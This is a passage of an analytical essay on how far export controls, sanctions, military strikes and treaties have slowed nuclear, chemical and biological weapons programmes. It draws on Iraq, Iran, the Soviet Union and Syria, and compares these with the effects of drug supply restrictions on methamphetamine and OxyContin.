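Suspicious purchases can also mislead. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions suggested they were for uranium enrichment, and samples it later gave the US government had traces of highly enriched uranium. Iraq also ordered aluminium tubes, but they turned out to be for rocket motors. By then, American officials had used them to argue for the 2003 invasion.

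### Can states manage without imports?

Jenkins, a former British diplomat, notes in a commentary on Kemp's work that American specialists have been divided since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of technology or to address governments' reasons for wanting the bomb. Kemp favours addressing the reasons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters can control. If so, export controls slow only states that choose to import.

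Kemp's evidence includes the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that he and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, went no further. Kemp thinks the technical barrier was once real but disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges. He also thinks a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect, which would weaken inspections as well.

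The main problem with this argument is that the states that caused the most alarm did import. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, lists Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as countries that could not make centrifuges on their own and concentrated on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. The examples of Italy and Sweden are weak evidence of what Libya could have done. One of the old secret studies made a similar distinction, according to the National Security Archive's summary. It estimated that a country starting from nothing would take about 5 years to produce highly enriched uranium if it was highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden, about 6.5 if it was intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil, and about 8 if it was non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt. A country in the last group would also need an industrial country's help and would struggle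 to keep the plant secret.

Kemp can answer that these estimates are sixty years old, and that a government may buy parts because it looks quicker, even when it could make them itself. Pakistan's abandoned simple centrifuge could support either side. It shows that Pakistan had a domestic option, but Montgomery thinks Pakistan turned to foreign suppliers because its own industry could not produce the machines.

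Kemp concedes that the ability to run a research programme still matters. He thinks that political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Badly governed states caused much of the alarm about proliferation, so a control that mainly hinders them may still be useful.

### Slow programmes and bad management

Hymans notes that nuclear weapons projects became slower and failed more often over time. All seven dedicated projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and they took about seventeen years on average. If technology were the main obstacle, bombs should have become easier to build as knowledge spread.

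Hymans argues, most fully in his 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, that most of the later projects were badly run. Scientists and engineers work well when they control their own work and believe in the goal. In states with strong, rule-bound bureaucracies, politicians have more to lose by interfering. In states that a "big man" rules through personal loyalty, politicians interfere constantly, and they do so more the more they want the bomb. China under Mao seems to be an exception, which Hymans explains by crediting the project's director, Nie Rongzhen, with protecting his experts from politics. China tested its first bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its target and two years before the Cultural Revolution, which would probably have wrecked the project.

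Hymans argues that the NPT and its controls explain only part of the slowdown, because inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown was already obvious by then. A lack of money doesn't explain it either, since the states whose projects failed had a higher average income per head at the start than those that succeeded.

McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013) includes two reviews of the book that raise cases that don't fit its argument. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union was the sort of state that should have failed, yet it ran the second most efficient programme in history. Hymans attributes this to Soviet leaders' respect for their nuclear scientists' autonomy, but then the type of state explains little. Fuhrmann also thinks Hymans dismisses rival explanations too quickly and never really shows that management matters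 at least as much as export controls. Gaurav Kampani observes that Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they achieved little. Kampani blames Iraq's shortage of skilled people, its weak industry and the authoritarian habits of its leading nuclear scientist. He also asks why the same regime succeeded with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons.

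The McAllister and colleagues roundtable lists six later failures: Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria. South Korea stopped under American pressure. War and then inspectors ended Iraq's programme, Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Libya traded its equipment away shortly after the BBC China was stopped. Bad management may have made some of these projects slow enough to stop, but other governments still had to stop them.

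There may be no correct way to divide the credit for the delay between export controls and bad management. Suppose a well-run project without controls takes seven years, bad management makes any project 50% longer, and controls make any project 60% longer. A badly run project under controls then takes 16.8 years (the percentages are invented to come out near Hymans's seventeen). Removing the controls would save 6.3 years and removing the bad management would save 5.6, a total of 11.9 years, but the whole delay is only 9.8. A missing part may hold up a frightened team dependent on dishonest suppliers, as Iraq's was, for a year, while a well-managed team can design around the part or learn to make it. Hymans and the defenders of export controls could therefore both be right about Iraq.

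Delay is unusually valuable here because governments change their minds. Brazil's security improved and it had less reason to want a bomb. South Africa dismantled its weapons when its politics changed. Like the race between defence and attack described earlier, there is a race between a government losing interest and its scientists finishing. If interest lasts fifteen years on average (another invented figure) and a project takes seven, the chance that the government gives up first is about 32%. If the project takes seventeen years, the chance rises to about 53%. On these assumptions, a control that only delayed projects would still prevent some of them.

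### The states that never started

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions deters governments from starting nuclear programmes. Sanctions have a poor reputation because they rarely stop a programme that is already under way. But a government that depends heavily on American trade or protection, and believes that it would lose them, won't start one. Since the late 1970s, when laws passed by Congress made the threat credible, only isolated regimes with little to lose have started programmes. Sanctions work worst on those regimes, so anyone who counts only the sanctions that the United States actually imposed sees mostly failures.

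This is a selection effect, like judging a burglar alarm only by the burglars who broke in anyway. Miller tests it with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have since. It also describes a strong correlation between dependence on the United States and not starting a programme.

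Countries that depend on the United States usually have its protection too, and so have less need for a bomb, which is an obvious difficulty for Miller's account. Michael Chase, another reviewer of Hymans's book, regards reassuring allies as an important function of America's own nuclear weapons. But protection alone can't explain why countries go without the bomb, because South Korea and Taiwan both had American protection in the 1970s and sought the bomb anyway, partly because they doubted the protection would last. They gave up after Washington threatened to withdraw support. The change in the late 1970s also fits Miller's account, although that decade brought other changes too, including the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject were largely persuaded. Julia MacDonald calls its emphasis on sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant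 body of evidence" in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*.

Miller and Kemp disagree less than their titles suggest. Kemp wants policy to address motives, and he explains the restraint of most states that could build nuclear weapons partly by their wish to keep good economic and security ties with countries such as the United States. The sanctions Miller discusses work through that wish. A threat to withdraw trade or protection also doesn't depend on intercepting shipments, so it doesn't leak as an export control does.

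A threat also fails to deter if the target doesn't expect to escape punishment by complying. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has repeatedly undermined that expectation. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, but crippling sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew him. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying. Some of the greatest harms of nonproliferation policy have thus fallen on countries that had complied, at least for a time.

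### What the bombing of Osirak did

Braut-Hegghammer's account of Osirak is the best-documented support for the claim that force can speed up a programme. Hymans agrees with her that Israel's 1981 air strike on the reactor set off Iraq's secret weapons programme. He thinks the unfinished reactor was no real proliferation threat, and that the attack made Iraq's scientists and engineers angry enough to respond enthusiastically to Saddam Hussein's order to build a weapon.

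The two scholars disagree about how far Iraq then got. Braut-Hegghammer thought it was on the threshold of a weapons capability by 1991. Hymans wrote that it had spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to make a single bomb quickly from a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied years earlier, but it made almost no progress on that either. If Hymans is right, the bombing greatly increased Iraq's effort without bringing it near a bomb.

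To count the years between 1981 and 1991 as time gained by Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor, its defenders would have to show that Saddam would have started a serious weapons programme at about the same time anyway, and that the reactor would have served it. Critics have a similar burden. Hymans warns that imagining Iraq finishing the bomb in the 1990s means assuming that many events went differently, starting with the invasion of Kuwait, which led to the war that exposed the programme.

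### Iran: estimates of time, and then no inspectors

Outsiders have measured time most closely in the case of Iran, usually by estimating its *breakout time*, the minimum time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Turning the material into a usable weapon would take longer. American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the nuclear agreement of 2015 and at about a year while Iran complied with it. In July 2024, six years after the United States left the agreement, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put it at one or two weeks.

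The agreement lengthened the time by cutting the number of working centrifuges, reducing the stock of enriched uranium and limiting enrichment to 3.67%. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

Breakout time is different from delay. When it rose from two or three months to a year, other governments gained nine or ten months of extra warning if Iran decided to make weapons material. The agreement could have delayed an Iranian bomb by much longer than that if Iran would otherwise have gone ahead during those years, or not at all if Iran had no such intention. The agreement also made cheating more likely to be noticed, and a year's warning is of little use unless someone notices that Iran has started. The agreement was politically weak because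 Iran could undo most of the physical limits within a few years of abandoning them, and it had much less reason to observe them after the United States left.

Sabotage bought less time, and nobody knows exactly how much. Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 machines, roughly a ninth of those installed. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration believed the whole sabotage campaign had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in 2013, arguing that the evidence of lasting damage was inconclusive and that Iran's enrichment had continued to grow. The officials had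 reason to think well of the operation. But enrichment could have kept growing even if Stuxnet had slowed it, so the growth does not show that the software had little effect.

Hymans offered a further explanation for Iran's slowness in 2013. He suspected that the country's best scientists were reluctant to commit fully to building a bomb for the ayatollahs. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* lists other explanations, including monitoring under the NPT, sabotaged imports and the killing of Iranian scientists. Hymans warned that an attack on Natanz would rally the scientists behind the government and could speed up the programme, as he believed had happened in Iraq.

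*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Persian text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, gives the following chronology. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the strikes continued until 24 June. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November.

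The United States and Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities again in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026. The heavy fighting wound down in April without a settlement. In October, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

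The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, 2026). Nobody from the agency has ever seen the plant. Diplomats suspect that it is in a network of tunnels, but its exact location and condition remain unconfirmed.

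Before June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected sites in Iran almost daily. In its report of 13 November 2026, it said it could not verify the location or state of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote that he could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material from peaceful use. Inspectors therefore cannot rule out a diversion, but this does not mean they have found one. In June, Grossi described a widespread impression that the highly enriched uranium was still near the Isfahan plant. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years.

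So far there is no public evidence that the attacks have sped up an Iranian bomb, as Hymans feared they would, and the absence of rebuilding at the known sites counts somewhat against his prediction. But Iraq's secret programme went unnoticed for most of a decade. If Iran had a small hidden plant and the missing uranium, the damage at the known sites would matter much less, and inspectors are best placed to rule that out. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, says they will not be allowed back to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and Iran's conditions have been met.

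## Chemical and biological weapons: two bans that members broke

The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear powers, but two later treaties each ban a whole class of weapons for every member. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, destroy both under supervision, and open their chemical industries to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Soviet Union cheated on the biological treaty on an enormous scale, and Syria cheated on the chemical one.

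Enforcement differs partly for practical reasons. Inspectors can't keep accounts of germs as they do of uranium, because stocks are small and easy to replace. Vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as weapons makers, and the biological treaty allows defensive research, so whether a laboratory breaks the treaty often depends on its owners' intent, which is hard to inspect.

### Twenty years of Soviet cheating

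The Soviet Union signed the biological treaty in April 1972. Its army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and the leadership greatly expanded this work soon after signing. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry. Most estimates put the programme's peak workforce at around 60,000. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives a detailed history.

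The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about it the next year, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this believable because cattle do get anthrax. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In 1992 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues investigated in Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

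In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected and told the British government that the programme was far larger than Western intelligence had assumed. Britain and the United States privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered an end to offensive work. In its declaration to the UN that year, Russia admitted to an offensive programme from 1946 to March 1992 but gave few details. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit suspect sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to them.

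The Soviet system kept this secret well. At the lower of Grimes's leak rates, about 4 leaks a year per million people who know a secret, 60,000 people would produce a leak about every four years. No senior insider reached the West until Pasechnik, some sixteen years after the expansion began. But most of the staff probably never knew the purpose of the whole programme, and they could not easily leave the country or talk to a newspaper. If only one in ten understood it, the expected wait for a leak rises to about 42 years.

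### What the biological treaty changed

Richard Guthrie, who has long reported on the treaty's meetings, points out that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators feared. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. But those fears, like Kennedy's warning of 25 nuclear powers, are weak evidence of what would have happened without a treaty.

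It is hard to name a country that gave up a large biological weapons programme because of the Biological Weapons Convention. The best-known renunciations came before the treaty opened for signature in 1972: Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s, and President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969. South Africa ran a small secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and closed it as apartheid ended. Iraq had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and stopped its programme only after it lost a war and UN inspectors arrived.

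Any larger effect must be on governments that never started a weapons programme. Nobody has tested for such an effect with biological weapons, as Miller did with nuclear sanctions, and there is no credible estimate of the delay in years. However, no government now openly claims to have biological weapons, so none can parade them, sell them or threaten an enemy with them. Hidden weapons are no use as a deterrent, and that alone may put off some governments that would otherwise want them.

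Critics also say the Soviet Union could sign the treaty at no risk and pose as a law-abiding state while building weapons that its rivals had given up. But the United States had already given them up, so the treaty did not disarm it. The Soviet expansion did not depend on the treaty either, since Soviet scientists had been urging the leadership to exploit the new methods of genetic engineering. The treaty more plausibly did harm by making Western governments less watchful. American spending on biological defence fell in the 1970s, although that decline began with Nixon's decision.

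The lack of inspections may also have strengthened the case in Moscow for expanding the Soviet programme. Former Soviet scientists have said they believed the Americans were cheating too, and inspectors could have reported that the American programme had really closed. Inspectors would have had more trouble exposing the Soviet programme, judging by how Russia behaved after it had promised access.

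### The chemical stockpile

The chemical treaty has a much better record on weapons that governments admitted to having. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. Russia and the United States had held more than nine-tenths of it. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2024) describes the organisation as being in a "post-destruction phase". The United States finished destroying its stockpile eleven years after the treaty's final deadline and spent tens of billions of dollars on the work.

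Supervised destruction covers only the weapons a government declares. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. In 2018, according to the British government, Russian agents used Novichok, a nerve agent, in an attempted assassination in the English city of Salisbury. The treaty removed the arsenals that armies could have used to fight a chemical war, but an assassination requires only a tiny amount of nerve agent.

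### Syria

In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month to ward off air strikes (AP, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, and an international operation destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

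Syrian forces used sarin again at Ltamenah in March 2017 and at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and chlorine at Douma in April 2018. *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), a Global Public Policy Institute study by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefels, counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war, about nine in ten of them after Ghouta. It attributed about 98% of the attacks to the government and the rest to Islamic State.

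Most of these attacks used chlorine, a clear case of displacement. Chlorine has too many ordinary uses to ban, although using it as a weapon is illegal. It is also much less deadly than sarin. The government attacked far more often after 2013 but never again killed as many people in one attack as it had at Ghouta. The worst of the later attacks, at Khan Shaykhun, killed around 90. The loss of most of the government's sarin ingredients probably explains much of the drop in deaths per attack. Fear of American retaliation may explain some of it too, as the United States bombed Syrian targets after both Khan Shaykhun and Douma.

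In Syria, unlike in the Soviet case, outsiders knew early that something was wrong. From 2014 inspectors compared Syria's declaration with their own samples and interviews and found discrepancies. By September 2021 Syria had amended the declaration 17 times and 20 issues remained open, according to Al-Bab (2021). But detecting the problem did not make Syria comply. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had, and Syria did nothing. In April 2021 the members imposed a mild penalty for gassing civilians, suspending some of Syria's rights in the organisation.

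The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, describes some of what Assad had hidden. Syria had declared 26 locations. The inspectors suspect more than 100 others and had visited just over 20 of them. At several of these that month, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo after inspectors heard about them. The OPCW had resolved seven of the 26 issues it had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014.

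The munitions included the type of rocket fired at Ghouta and the types of bomb dropped at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). In June the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions to the declaration. Syria regained its rights in July, and in August inspectors watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed, the first verified destruction there since 2014. The bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In early November a team found what it believes is more production or weapons equipment, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

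Nobody can yet calculate a leak rate, so comparing 42 empty bombs with 1,300 tonnes does not show that Assad gave up nearly everything. The inspectors have not seen most of the suspected sites, Israel bombed others after Assad fell, and officials had years to move or use up what they kept. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that anyone will ever produce a completely accurate declaration, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

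Still, the deal looks fairly good compared with air strikes, the alternative in 2013. Strikes could hardly have destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals safely, and might have left much of it in place. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, while Islamic State was overrunning large parts of the country. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, worries in Military Times that former officials could sell what remains to armed groups. The deal greatly reduced the amount they could sell.

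### Stigma or uselessness?

Most countries have never used these weapons, even though most never faced much enforcement. The political scientist Richard Price offers one explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He traces the taboo to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before any army had adopted them. Other new weapons caused outrage and then became normal, but gas was still treated as a separate category after both sides broke the ban in the First World War, and governments renewed the prohibition in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. In Price's view, a violation doesn't refute a taboo, because the taboo still penalizes a government that has to lie about using gas and whose use of it others treat as a scandal.

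The rival explanation is that generals had already decided to give up weapons they didn't want, and the treaties recorded that decision. Gas drifts with the wind, masks and suits protect trained troops, and attackers must cross the ground they have poisoned. By a common estimate, gas caused only about 1% of military deaths in the First World War. Germs work slowly and may infect the side that releases them. Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and he could renounce them because the United States had nuclear weapons.

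To tell the two apart, we need cases in which the weapons would have been useful and the user had little to fear. The Pacific war in 1945 is the best example for Price's view. American commanders considered using gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, and Japan by then had little ability to retaliate with gas. The United States did not use it, but until May 1945 it also had to consider German retaliation in Europe. Another political scientist, Jeffrey Legro, argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that armed forces neglected gas because it didn't suit their established ways of fighting, an explanation distinct from both stigma and uselessness.

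The known violations count against a simple version of the uselessness theory. The Soviet Union would not have employed tens of thousands of people for two decades on weapons it thought worthless. The violations fit better with a narrower version, in which gas works only against people with little or no protection. Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Iraq against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, and Syria all used it on such people. These cases also count against Price's account, since the taboo failed when the temptation was strongest. He can answer that the taboo always protected people whom the users regarded as civilised better than it protected others, but that makes it a weaker safeguard.

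Stigma is much better at explaining how outsiders react. Bombs and bullets killed hundreds of thousands of Syrians, and gas killed a small fraction of that number, but the United States threatened air strikes in 2013 and carried them out in 2017 and 2018 because of gas. Nobody would have singled out gas if it were merely a poor weapon. Without that reaction, Syria would have had no reason to give up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The secrecy of violators is weaker evidence of stigma, because a government may hide its weapons out of fear of being bombed rather than shame.

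Most likely, well-armed states found these weapons easy to give up because they had little use for them, and stigma then gave other states more reason to avoid them. Some of Nixon's advisers wanted this outcome. A country with nuclear weapons had more to gain from making a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy disreputable than from keeping it.

The war in Ukraine is now testing the taboo between two large armies. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents on the battlefield. The treaty forbids this, although police may use them. Britain cites a Ukrainian investigation published in November 2026 and wants the OPCW to identify those responsible. If the accusation is right, some chemicals are useful even against a modern army. Russia may have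 chosen mild agents over nerve gas because of the taboo, or because it judged that shells and drones kill well enough.

### Talks on verifying the biological treaty

Members of the biological treaty spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have required declarations and site visits. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members set up a working group to try again to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include compliance and verification.

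Guthrie's reports on the group's August 2026 session describe a draft that is nearly finished but could still fail. The secretariat counted 93.5% of the text as formally or informally agreed. But the negotiators work by consensus, and every agreed paragraph is provisional until they accept the whole text. On the opening day, some delegations objected in public to wording they had accepted in private. Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Exporting and importing countries also disagree over export licences. Importers want to be able to challenge refusals that they say block peaceful trade, which is one of the burdens the ban places on legitimate users.

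Even if negotiators agreed on the whole draft, it would not create inspectors. On verification, it proposes another working group. Negotiators have settled most of the list of subjects the new group would discuss, but not whether anything it produces could bind members. The current group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, and must report to a conference of all members in 2027. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The current group's chairman wants the 2027 conference to be able to put decisions into effect at once, because anything left to the next conference would have to wait until 2032.

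## Medicines and illegal drugs: what happened when supply was cut

People evade restrictions on drugs at least as much as restrictions on chemical and germ weapons, but the effects of drug restrictions are much easier to measure. Nobody knows how many chemical weapons Syria kept, or how many governments would have made germ weapons without a treaty. For drugs, coroners record overdose deaths, hospitals count admissions, and undercover police buy samples for laboratory testing. When supply drops on a known date, researchers can compare the months before and after it. They can also compare the places that depended most on that supply with those that depended least.

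### Methamphetamine: a shortage that faded within eighteen months

In the 1990s, American producers made much of their methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, from ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are ingredients of cold and asthma medicines. In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two large suppliers of these ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia traced the effects in *The War on Drugs* (2009), using the DEA's price and purity data and California records of hospital admissions, drug treatment and arrests.

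The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and felony arrests for methamphetamine by 50%. Methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55%. Property crime and violent crime did not fall substantially.

The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests took longer, but all were close to their old levels within eighteen months. Judging by price alone would have put the end of the shortage about a year too early.

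A temporary effect can still be worth having when the harm recurs every month. Suppose hospital admissions halved at once and then rose steadily to their old level over eighteen months. The closures would have prevented about four and a half months of admissions at the old rate, which is a good result from closing two companies.

The study's main weakness is that it examines one event, mostly by comparing before with after. Some other change in 1995 could have reduced admissions or arrests, but it is unlikely that the price tripled and purity collapsed at the same moment for an unrelated reason. It is harder to know whether anyone could repeat the success. Dobkin and Nicosia thought this was quite possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. In a passage reproduced in Adam Shostack's blog post *It's hard to change a market*, they attributed it to the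 small number of suppliers and doubted that the approach would work as well for cocaine or heroin. The DEA had found a chokepoint, but producers got round it within months.

Evidence this good was unusual. In *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, Harold Pollack complained that policymakers demand proof that prevention and treatment are worth the money but seldom ask for the same proof for enforcement.

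Later restrictions affected ordinary shoppers. Several American states limited over-the-counter sales of pseudoephedrine, and a federal law of 2005 moved it behind the pharmacy counter, capped purchases and required buyers to show identification. The state limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about 36%, but there was no sign that people used less of the drug or that police made fewer drug arrests. In 2010 Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi with a synthetic control, a blend of other states, much as West and colleagues did for protected forests. They found fewer small laboratories but no effect on the price of methamphetamine, and they think production may have moved out of state.

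Much of the production moved to Mexico, where trafficking organisations made methamphetamine in bulk. When Mexico also restricted pseudoephedrine in 2008, the traffickers switched to other ingredients. By the early 2020s, more than 30,000 Americans a year were dying of overdoses involving methamphetamine or similar stimulants, although many had also taken fentanyl. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. According to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, controls on ingredients there brought no clear benefit to public health, and organised crime became more involved.

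The retail limits may still have done some good. Home laboratories catch fire, explode and poison the children who live there, so closing them helps even if drug use doesn't fall. D'Este, an economist then at the University of Warwick, also found that the limits reduced crime. His estimates imply that a 10% drop in the number of laboratories reduced crime by about 2% to 3%. This is hard to reconcile with the 1995 closures, which had no such effect, unless the laboratories themselves attracted crime or their customers differed from other users.

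The restriction hurt people with colds. Marginal Revolution's *The War on Drugs* (2009) used Dobkin and Nicosia's results to argue that Americans had given up easy access to a useful decongestant and got little in return. Many manufacturers put another decongestant, phenylephrine, in the medicines that stayed on open shelves. In 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded unanimously that phenylephrine does not relieve congestion when taken by mouth. So for almost two decades, the restriction had moved many law-abiding buyers to a product that didn't work, while methamphetamine users could still get their drug.

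### OxyContin and the move to heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that Purdue Pharma began selling in 1996. It is an opioid, like morphine and heroin. Each pill releases a large dose over twelve hours, but people who misused it could get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, without public notice, Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that was much harder to misuse this way.

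Patients who took the pill as directed got the same pain relief at the same price, and the share of Americans who reported misusing it fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. The restriction would therefore score extremely high on Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio, which compares the reduction in misuse with the reduction in legitimate use. But the ratio doesn't measure what people did after they stopped misusing the pill.

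Heroin deaths had been fairly stable for a decade, but between 2010 and 2014 they more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Two teams of economists tried to find out whether the new pill was responsible. Purdue had introduced it everywhere at once, so neither team could compare states with and without it.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares states by how common OxyContin misuse was before the change. The rates varied widely, with 0.26% of people in Illinois misusing it in a year, compared with 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states like Rhode Island, and they did. Before 2010, states with high and low misuse had nearly identical levels and trends in heroin deaths. Then they diverged, and by 2013 each additional percentage point of earlier misuse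 was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

Other policies changed around 2010, so Alpert and colleagues checked whether those could explain the pattern. Policies against painkiller misuse in general should have had their largest effects in the states where such misuse was most common. But once the researchers accounted for OxyContin misuse, painkiller misuse in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths. Heroin prices did not fall more in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, and cocaine deaths did not show the same pattern.

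Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Nationally, the heroin death rate rose by 101% in those years, and they calculate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill. This national estimate is less certain than the comparison between states, because they had to estimate what would have happened in a state where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no such state exists. Critics have also pointed out that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge a slight increase in deaths from 2007, but reply that it can't explain such a sharp change in 2010.

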